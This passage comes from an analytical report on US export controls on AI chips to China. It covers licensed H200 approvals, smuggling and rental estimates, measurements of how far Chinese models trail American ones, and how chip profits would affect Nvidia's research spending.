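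The approvals come within about 2% of CNAS's and IAPS's estimates of the cap, so BIS may have approved as many chips as its rule allowed. The 3.4 million applied for is a better guide to what the sellers hoped to ship, and it is slightly above McGuire's scenario. However, applications are not firm orders, and several sellers may have applied to supply the same buyer.

The chips approved for China would have made a large fleet if they had all arrived. For comparison, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts OpenAI's entire computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1.1 million H200s. But the entries in the U.S. records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

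The Chinese government was a large part of the reason. Forkast reported that by May the US government had approved H200 sales to ten major Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Lenovo, but that the deals stalled while the buyers waited for the Chinese government's permission. In July a US official described deliveries as very small. Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for its third fiscal quarter, which ended in late October, and halted sales in November.

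Nvidia did not say how many chips that was. Invezz, again citing Reuters, put the price of an H200 at about $27,000 for Chinese buyers, so $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips. The Institute for Progress found prices of $40,000 to $55,000 for single H200 cards in May 2025, which would mean only 44,000 to 60,000 chips. The lower price is probably the better guide because it is more recent and applies to bulk orders from China. If the revenue included servers or networking equipment, the true number of chips is smaller.

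Even 89,000 chips would be only a tenth of the approved number and 3% of McGuire's three million. Adding them to the Institute for Progress's first model lowers the US advantage from 31 times to about 27 times if there is no smuggling, and from 11.7 times to about 11 times if there is.

The formula from the theory section turns these quantities into research speed. The table below takes 2.6 million H100-equivalents as China's stock, gives compute a weight of 0.4 and treats every chip as an H200:

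| Chips delivered | Increase in China's stock | Increase in Chinese research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 44,000 to 89,000 (estimated from Nvidia's quarter) | 2% to 3% | about 1% |
| 880,000 (all approved chips) | 34% | 12% |
| 3 million (McGuire's scenario) | 115% | 36% |
| 3.4 million (all requested chips) | 131% | 40% |

The 30% increase in the worked example is therefore close to what the approved licences would have produced. The sales Nvidia reported for the quarter added about a tenth as much.

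The scenario studies were right that large sales would change the balance, but most of them overestimated how readily China would buy. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia imports to be short-lived or limited, because domestic factories could not meet demand. Instead, the restrictions lasted for most of the period in which sales were legal. Phillips-Robins came closest by predicting a trickle of sales. He expected Washington to ration the chips, though he also foresaw delays in Beijing.

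Legal sales had been much larger in 2024, when roughly one million Nvidia chips reached China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of those were H800s and H20s, which are weaker than the H200, so the difference in computing power is smaller than the difference in the number of chips. Even so, allowing H200 sales did not bring legal trade back to its earlier level.

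### Smuggled chips

Smuggling added far more compute than the licensed H200 sales did. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these arrived in 2025, more than five times the highest estimate for Nvidia's quarter of licensed sales.

Epoch AI reached the total by combining two estimates. For the first, it started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged or reported in indictments and press investigations. It lowered that figure because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected cases, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, and got 700,000.

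Other estimates are similar. CNAS researchers put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch took part of its market model from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

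Trade statistics are a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap shows that chip smuggling could easily have reached billions of dollars, although it does not prove smuggling and covers only one route.

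A more recent article, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), says that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. In the two largest cases in Epoch's database, each $1 billion of hardware contained about 55,000 to 65,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, $10 billion of hardware would contain about 550,000 to 650,000, close to Epoch's median.

In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis report more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H200s, which is within Epoch's range but well above its median. Accounting for newer chips, which do more work per watt, would raise this estimate, and allowing for cooling would lower it. The estimate may also include chips that arrived in 2026.

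### Rented compute and the November rule

Counts of chips inside China leave out the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, and most leading developers do not own the chips they use. Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre may therefore count as foreign compute even if a Chinese laboratory uses all of them.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses chip supply to set an upper limit on how much China could be renting. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American chip designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025, then subtracts chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to the leading American laboratories. That leaves about nine million for rent, which is a generous limit because most of those serve customers outside China.

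Chinese users rent about 900,000 H100-equivalents of compute, by a rough estimate, or a third of all the compute available to them. ChinaTalk puts that total at about 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate subtracts the 1.2 million or so that Epoch's figures imply for legal imports and domestic production, and Epoch's median of 660,000 for smuggling. It is very uncertain, because the bottom of ChinaTalk's range would leave almost nothing for rental and the top would leave nearly three million.

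The licence requirement of November 2026 puts most of this rented compute at risk. If Chinese companies lost all 900,000 rented H100-equivalents, they would lose about a quarter of the 3.5 million available to them. With the same weight of 0.4, their research would slow by about 11%. That slowdown would nearly cancel the gain from delivering every approved chip, and it is several times the gain from the chips Nvidia sold.

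The actual loss will probably be smaller, because the rule has exemptions and BIS can still license large rentals. The rule also doesn't affect smuggled chips already running in China, although its licence requirements for countries such as Malaysia may slow further smuggling. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, finds that a policy between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement is more likely than either.

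If H200 sales resumed, each chip sold would add more to China's computing power than it would have a year earlier. Under the rule, Chinese companies can no longer rent chips freely abroad, so fewer of the H200s would replace rented ones.

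## The record of Chinese models and what their developers say

Chinese models trail American ones, and their developers complain about a lack of chips, as we would expect if a chip shortage slows research. Yet the United States has about seven times China's compute, and the best Chinese model of late 2026 is only months behind the best American one. Whether this counts against the export controls depends on how analysts measure the gap and on what keeps it small.

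### How to measure a lag in months

Analysts usually express the gap between Chinese and American models as time. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests, find when an American model first scored as high, and count the days since.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed, meaning that customers can use them only through the developer's service. Comparing open and closed models is therefore close to comparing the two countries.

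Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. On the same index, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

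This is a backward-looking gap. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's best American model. When Kimi K3 appeared, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months, but projected that Chinese models would need 11 months from April 2026 to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

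Chinese models probably took less time to match Mythos Preview than scaling01 had forecast. Seven months after Mythos Preview launched, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 had rated almost equal to Mythos Preview, on the Artificial Analysis index. But Chinese models do better on that index than on the one behind scaling01's forecast.

### Why the estimates disagree

Other estimates range from three to ten months. They come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score; the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026); the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*; Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026); and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, another Epoch analysis.

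| Source | Models and abilities compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | open and closed, general | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, general | since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| UK AISI | open and closed, cybersecurity | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | open and closed, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
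| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models, cybersecurity | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | open and closed, length of tasks completed | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | open and closed, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general | December 2026 | 3 months |

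Estimates of the lag differ partly because of how they treat ties. In its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI counted an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score higher outright, the lag would grow from four months to six. Open models were 8 points behind, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap in points equals about seven months of progress.

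The choice of tests matters more. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, and DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of about two months. CAISI found a gap of eight months. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that developers could not easily have trained on. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's unpublished software test, the scores were 44% and 78%, and on a set of largely secret abstract puzzles, they were 46% and 79%.

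*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, and Chinese developers apparently do this more.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and might welcome evidence that China is behind. But its results are hard to dismiss, because it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the public science test and has praised Chinese models as well as criticized them. In November 2025, for example, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model to date, though still behind the leading American models.

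The gap also depends on the field. Barry's October 2026 estimate covers cybersecurity. Epoch gave the best open model in that field, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, which places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

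British and American government testers also found a wide gap between Kimi K3 and American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control of the software in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

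### What public scores leave out

American developers sometimes hold back their best models. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5, only on 9 June. An estimate of China's lag based on public releases would have been up to three and a half months too short at that level of ability. Chinese developers also test their models before release, so the estimate is off only by the difference between the two countries' delays. scaling01 thinks American laboratories spend about a month longer on safety testing than Chinese ones.

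Chinese developers may also owe part of their scores to American models. Distillation means training a model on another model's answers, which costs far less than working out how to produce them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls, so it stands to gain if the charge is believed. DeepSeek has said that the web pages it used to train V3 contained text written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not deliberately distil those models for R1.

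According to The Decoder, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Kimi K3's weak cyber results fit the accusation, plausibly because public American models refuse many requests to write attacks, which leaves few good answers to copy. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into Kimi K3's cyber abilities.

Distillation makes the measured gap smaller than the gap in research ability. A developer that relies on it can follow closely but will struggle to move ahead, because it needs someone else's better model to learn from. Distillation also weakens the link between chips and progress, since the American developer has already spent the computing power on the experiments.

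Some features of the measurements exaggerate the gap. Raschka measures the lag to the date a developer publishes a model's weights, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's 11 days after announcing the model. The measured lag also grows between releases, even if the Chinese developer already has a better model it hasn't released. These effects add days or weeks to the estimate, while counting unreleased American models and using private tests can each add months. The true gap in late 2026 is therefore probably larger than Raschka's three months, and perhaps closer to the six to eight months measured with stricter tests.

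### What Chinese developers say about chips

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been his company's problem, but that the embargo on advanced chips was. He had little reason to exaggerate, since DeepSeek was not raising money and the remark was awkward for a government that wanted to show that China could do without American chips. In a December 2025 technical paper, DeepSeek said that its V3.2 model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

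Answering questions on Reddit in November 2025, Moonshot's staff said that they trained on Nvidia's H800 and that they had fewer and worse chips than American laboratories. They also said that they put every chip to good use, a claim that could help a start-up attract customers and investors.

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute and used much of it for next-generation research, whereas Alibaba used most of its compute to serve customers. At the same event Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, even though Zhipu had listed its shares in Hong Kong two days earlier, which gave him a financial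 reason to sound optimistic. That month Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of computing capacity.

Lin's description matters for the formula in the theory section, which assumed that Chinese companies would use new chips in the same proportions as old ones. If companies serve customers first and leave the remaining chips for research, a shortage cuts research chips by a larger percentage than the total supply. Extra chips would also help research more than the formula implies, at least once customers had enough.

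Tencent's president, Martin Lau, by contrast, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, and he was similarly confident in August. In November, however, Tencent said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because AI chips were hard to get. Lau had an interest in reassuring shareholders each time, and blaming supply sounds better than admitting weak demand or a change of plan. But the spending did fall short, which makes the November statement easier to believe.

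Zhipu also played down the controls at first. When the US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, the company said the decision would not substantially affect its business.

These interests could bias what developers say in different ways. A developer that is behind can blame chips, and one that wants more licences for Nvidia chips might say either that it badly needs the chips or that the controls are pointless. The most credible evidence comes from statements that went against the speaker's interests, such as Liang's and Tang's, and from decisions to turn away customers or underspend a budget. All of this evidence indicates a real shortage, and it suggests that the shortage affected services and the number of experiments more than any single training run.

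### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example of success with few chips. The company reported training it on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China with slower links between chips. Training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. Earlier that year, Meta had used 31 million chip-hours, about eleven times as many, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

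Most of the saving came from the model's design. Llama 3.1 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word). V3 is a mixture of experts, a network divided into many specialised parts, only a few of which are used for each token. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, about an eleventh of Llama's number. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and compressed the data that the model stores about earlier text.

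DeepSeek made other changes to work around the H800's slow links between chips. It avoided a common way of splitting each layer of a model across chips, because the slow links would have made it inefficient. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the final run cost $5.6 million. This figure excludes earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries and the price of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation. R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 to reason at length before answering, added only $294,000 and used 512 H800s, according to DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*. Both models therefore came from a company with a large stock of American chips, many of which it had bought while export rules still allowed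 it.

In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. Training kept failing, even with Huawei engineers on site, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the fact that no successor called R2 appeared that year.

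The hardware behind DeepSeek's 2026 models is disputed. In December 2025 *The Information* reported that the company was using smuggled Blackwell chips, but Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia. The official gave no public proof and was defending a policy that smuggling undermines.

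DeepSeek released that model, V4, in April. It had adapted V4 to run on Huawei chips, which shows that those chips can serve the model but not which chips were used to train it. Although DeepSeek is the company most often cited as proof that chips hardly matter, it said at the time that a lack of high-end compute limited how many users it could serve with V4 Pro, its best model. It also said that V4 Pro's price would fall once Huawei delivered new systems later in the year.

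### Did scarcity make researchers more efficient?

Critics often argue that the controls backfired because Chinese researchers who could not buy more chips learned to do more with each one. If so, Chinese models should need less training compute than American models of the same date to reach the same score. The methods for saving compute should also have appeared in response to the shortage, and laboratories with plenty of chips should not have found them on their own.

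Epoch AI's data give some support to the claim about compute. The table gives its estimates in trillions of trillions of operations:

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 33 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | China | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated) | China | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
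| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, three months of general progress would explain a factor of only 1.3, leaving a factor of about six unexplained. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with an eleventh of the compute.

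These ratios probably make the Chinese models look better than they are. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. If Chinese developers distilled American models, American developers bore some of the development cost, and public tests favour Chinese models. Comparing models of similar size reduces these problems a little. Alibaba's Qwen3 outscored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by five points with nearly the same compute, but the margins of error overlap, and gpt-oss was not OpenAI's best work.

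In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) examined the topics of scientific papers and found that China's relative emphasis on saving compute, in areas such as model compression and more efficient inference, rose after the 2022 controls. They acknowledge that this is a correlation. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rule and changed AI research everywhere, so it could also have contributed to the shift. More papers on efficiency also don't necessarily mean more efficient models. In the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times the compute of the best foreign ones for the same result.

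The main methods in V3 also came partly from American companies. Google researchers published a large mixture-of-experts language model in 2017, and Nvidia had built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for training large models. DeepSeek's compressed attention cache, introduced in May 2024, has a better claim to originality. DeepSeek wrote its workarounds for slow links between chips in response to the controls. With H100s, it would have needed them less, and the engineers who wrote them could have worked on something else.

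American developers have used some of the same methods. Llama 4, released just over three months after V3, was Meta's first mixture-of-experts model, and Epoch AI lists one version as using 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has a similar design. This does not prove that either company learned the design from DeepSeek, and the leading closed laboratories do not publish enough to tell. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3 performed like American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with normal progress. He supports the export controls, but his estimate of the lag agrees with independent estimates.

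Moonshot's recent success came from using more compute per model, which fits the efficiency argument poorly. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and scaling01 judges that it still reasons less efficiently than American models. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes K3 as the result of a laboratory scaling up known methods. However, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests, though it compared prices, which may not reflect costs.

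Scarcity very likely pushed Chinese engineers towards particular ways of saving compute. The controls backfired only if those savings outweighed the lost compute. If compute has a weight of 0.4, a laboratory with half the chips does research at 76% of its former speed, and better methods would have to raise that speed by 32% to make up the loss. Those methods would also have to be ones the laboratory would not have found with more chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on far more hardware.

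### What a small gap proves

The record rules out the strongest hope for the controls, that they would keep China from building advanced models at all, but it is weaker evidence that the controls had no effect. Suppose the two countries have equally good staffs and China has a seventh of the compute. With the weight of 0.4 on compute, Chinese research runs at 46% of American speed. If effort turns into efficiency as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the Chinese lag would then settle at eight or nine months. Smaller training runs would lengthen the lag, while published research and distillation would shorten it. A measured lag of three to eight months is therefore compatible with a large slowdown in Chinese research.

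A country's best model is also a poor measure of its total chip supply. DeepSeek's V3 needed 2,048 chips, while China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. One company can gather enough chips for a leading model while others turn customers away for lack of them. Much of the compute behind these models reached Chinese developers despite the controls, through permitted chips such as the H800, smuggling and rental abroad, so the record of models built under loose controls doesn't show what strict ones would do.

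The gap also doesn't prove that the controls worked. Epoch's series begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it can't show how large the gap was before the controls. The United States also has far more private investment in AI than China, $285.9 billion compared with $12.4 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). American developers might have led by several months even without export controls.

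Estimates of the lag are too imprecise to settle the argument over chip sales. Delivering all 880,000 approved chips would speed up Chinese research by about 12%, which on the same assumptions would shorten the lag by five or six weeks. Estimates of the lag for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, differ by nearly six months.

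## Company accounts and firm studies: what chip profits do for American research

American firms also profit from selling chips to China. The worked example in the theory section assumed that the seller would spend a fifth of that profit on research. Nvidia's accounts suggest that a fifth is too high, because the company already earns far more than it chooses to spend on research.

### Nvidia's sales and China's share of them

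Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%. Operating expenses, which include all of its research, were $9.2 billion, and operating profit was $77.5 billion.

China provided little of this. The $2.4 billion of licensed chip sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter was 2% of its revenue. Before the 2022 controls, China's share was about a quarter, as Nvidia's annual reports show. The amounts are in billions of dollars, and each fiscal year ends in late January of the year named:

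| Fiscal year | Revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research spending | Paid to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% | 7.3 | 10.4 |
| 2024 | 60.9 | 10.3 | 17% | 8.7 | 9.9 |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 17.1 | 13% | 12.9 | 34.5 |

The figures for China include Hong Kong and cover gaming graphics cards as well as AI chips. They are based on billing address, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies bought through subsidiaries elsewhere.

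China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved in three years, but Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled, because the rules still allowed weaker chips and demand for AI was growing everywhere. Revenue from China fell sharply after Washington blocked the H20 chip in April 2025, from $5.5 billion in the quarter to April to $2.8 billion in the next.

By late 2026 Nvidia expected to grow quickly without China. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, gives a revenue forecast of about $130 billion for the following quarter, with none from AI processors for Chinese data centres. Nvidia also raised its revenue growth forecast for the next fiscal year to about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

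### Where an extra dollar would go

Nvidia can put its profit into chip research, invest it in AI developers or pay it to shareholders. To judge how a sale to China would affect American research, we need to know where an extra dollar of profit would go, which may not be where the average dollar goes.

Nvidia's research spending has grown much more slowly than its sales. Between the quarters ending in October 2025 and October 2026, revenue rose by $58.8 billion and operating expenses rose by $3.4 billion, or about 6 cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Research made up about four-fifths of operating expenses in fiscal 2025, so research spending probably rose by about 5 cents for each extra dollar of revenue, compared with the 9 cents used in the worked example.

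The 880,000 approved chips would have brought in about $24 billion at $27,000 each. At 5 cents of extra research spending per dollar of sales, Nvidia would have spent about $1.2 billion more on research, or 4% of its current annual research budget. Better chips help American AI research by giving laboratories more compute for their money. If Nvidia's research normally improves its chips' value for money by 40% a year, and 4% more research makes that progress 4% faster, American laboratories would get about 1% more compute from a year's purchases. With a weight of 0.4 on compute, their research would speed up by about 0.5%. This estimate is on the high side, because research gains usually grow more slowly than the budget.

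Investments in AI developers could help more directly, because a laboratory can spend the money on chips and researchers straight away. In the April 2026 interview with Huang, Patel cited reports that Nvidia had put up to $30 billion into OpenAI and $10 billion into Anthropic. He also mentioned $2 billion for CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, and a promise to back the company with up to $6.3 billion. An Nvidia handout also lists a planned $5 billion for a partnership with Intel.

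These sums overstate the gain to research. Other investors might have supplied some of the money, since both laboratories had risen greatly in value by then. When chips are scarce, a laboratory with more money also gets chips that another buyer wanted. American AI research gains if that buyer was a bank, but not if it was an equally good laboratory. Much of the money also returns to Nvidia as payment for chips.

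The largest of the three uses is payments to shareholders. Nvidia paid them $28.1 billion in the latest quarter, three times its operating expenses, mostly by buying back its own shares. In September 2026 its board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, and in late October the company still had $227.3 billion left to spend on them. Shareholders may invest some of their money in AI companies, but they can spend it on anything. A company usually buys back shares when it has money left after paying for the projects it wants, so most of the extra profit from China would probably go to shareholders too.

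Nvidia also commits money to its suppliers, which could eventually produce more chips. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. The increase is about ten times the profit Nvidia would have made on all the approved chips.

### Does money limit Nvidia's research?

If a company has good research projects that it can't afford, its research spending should fall when its income falls. Nvidia's income from China has fallen twice since 2022, and its research spending grew both times.

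In fiscal 2023, Nvidia's revenue from China fell by 19% and its net profit fell by more than half, to $4.4 billion, but its research spending rose by 39%. It also paid shareholders more than twice its profit. The export controls were in force for only the last few months of the year, and a slump in sales of gaming chips caused much of the decline. The year is still a test of how Nvidia responds to lost income, whatever the cause.

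The H20 episode is a cleaner test because the loss was sudden and the government caused it. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion for H20 chips and parts it could no longer sell. It also could not fill $2.5 billion of orders, and it expected to lose another $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. The write-off was larger than the $4.0 billion Nvidia spent on research that quarter, but research spending was still 47% higher than a year earlier, and it rose to $4.3 billion in the next quarter. Nvidia also paid shareholders $14.3 billion in the quarter of the write-off.

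Huang's remarks mostly agree with this record. Patel asked why Nvidia, with all its money and engineers, did not develop several very different kinds of chip at once. Huang answered that it could, but "we don't have a better idea". He said Nvidia had simulated the alternatives and found them worse, and that if he had more money, he would put more behind its existing design.

Two of Huang's other remarks seem to suggest the opposite. He said that no company could afford the research needed to keep redesigning its chips for older factories, but added that he would do it "in a heartbeat" if the world could never add more chipmaking capacity. He was therefore describing a project that isn't worth its cost at present.

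Huang also said that Nvidia was not in a position to invest billions in Anthropic when the laboratory first needed the money, and that Google and Amazon invested instead. However, Nvidia spent $9.5 billion on share buybacks in fiscal 2024, the year Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Huang admitted that he had expected companies like Anthropic to raise the money from venture capitalists, so poor judgement seems to have mattered more than a lack of cash.

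Access to China could still encourage research even if sales there don't fund it. A chip design costs the same whether Nvidia sells one million chips or two million, so a bigger market makes more designs worth paying for. A Fox News opinion article puts the lost sales to China at $50 billion a year. That would add 11% to Nvidia's revenue at the latest quarter's rate, enough to justify some research projects that are not quite worth funding now. But under the January 2026 rule, China could buy only Hopper chips, which Nvidia had designed years earlier. Such sales encourage new research only if Nvidia expects to sell today's designs to China once they are old.

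### China profit beside American AI spending

American cloud companies spend so much on AI that even a large profit from selling chips to China would be small in comparison. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion, most of it for data centres and the chips inside them.

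The table compares this total with three levels of Chinese sales, using the worked example's profit margin and government share.

| Case | Sales to China | Profit left | Share of the four companies' 2026 capital spending | Days of Nvidia's operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $1.1 billion | 0.1% | 1 |
| All approved chips | $24 billion | $11 billion | 1.4% | 13 |
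| Annual sales in the Fox News article | $50 billion | $22.5 billion | 3% | 26 |

The Fox News article puts the lost profit at $35 billion because it applies a 70% margin and leaves out the government's share. It also assumes no displacement.

If Nvidia gave the whole $22.5 billion to American laboratories every year, and they bought 3% more compute with it, their research would speed up by about 1.2%. Chinese laboratories would meanwhile get $50 billion worth of chips, about twice as many as the licences allowed.

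### Evidence from other chip firms

Studies of the wider industry find larger losses. The most careful is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, revised in February 2025. Two of its four authors work for the Federal Reserve and the other two for the University of Massachusetts Amherst, so chip companies had no obvious influence on the work.

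They studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had landed on one of three US trade blacklists. They compared each supplier with firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no blacklisted customers, from three years before the listing to three years after. The sample for company accounts had 655 firms, 126 of them affected, and covered 2007 to 2022. These were the main results for affected suppliers:

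- revenue fell by 8.6% and the number of employees by 6.6%;
- operating profit fell by an amount equal to 25% of its average;
- share prices fell by 2.5% within 20 trading days, or $857 million for the average firm and $130 billion for all 156 firms in the share-price sample;
- capital spending did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

The suppliers also did not gain customers in the United States or allied countries during the three years to replace those they lost. They even cut ties with Chinese companies that were not blacklisted, probably because they feared these companies would pass the goods on to those that were. The blacklisted companies found new suppliers in China.

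The results are good evidence that controls cost suppliers money, but Crosignani and colleagues did not measure research spending. The job losses could include researchers, but steady capital spending suggests, as they argue, that firms protected their long-term plans. Their main comparison also left out 17 cases in which a later listing moved the supplier's share price more than the first did. This may have made the losses look larger, although they report similar but noisier results with those cases included.

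*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a study for ITIF, models a complete end to American chip sales in China. In that scenario, the American chip industry would lose $77 billion in annual sales and cut research spending by $14 billion, or 24%. In the mildest scenario, in which firms lose a tenth of their Chinese revenue, research spending would fall by about $1 billion.

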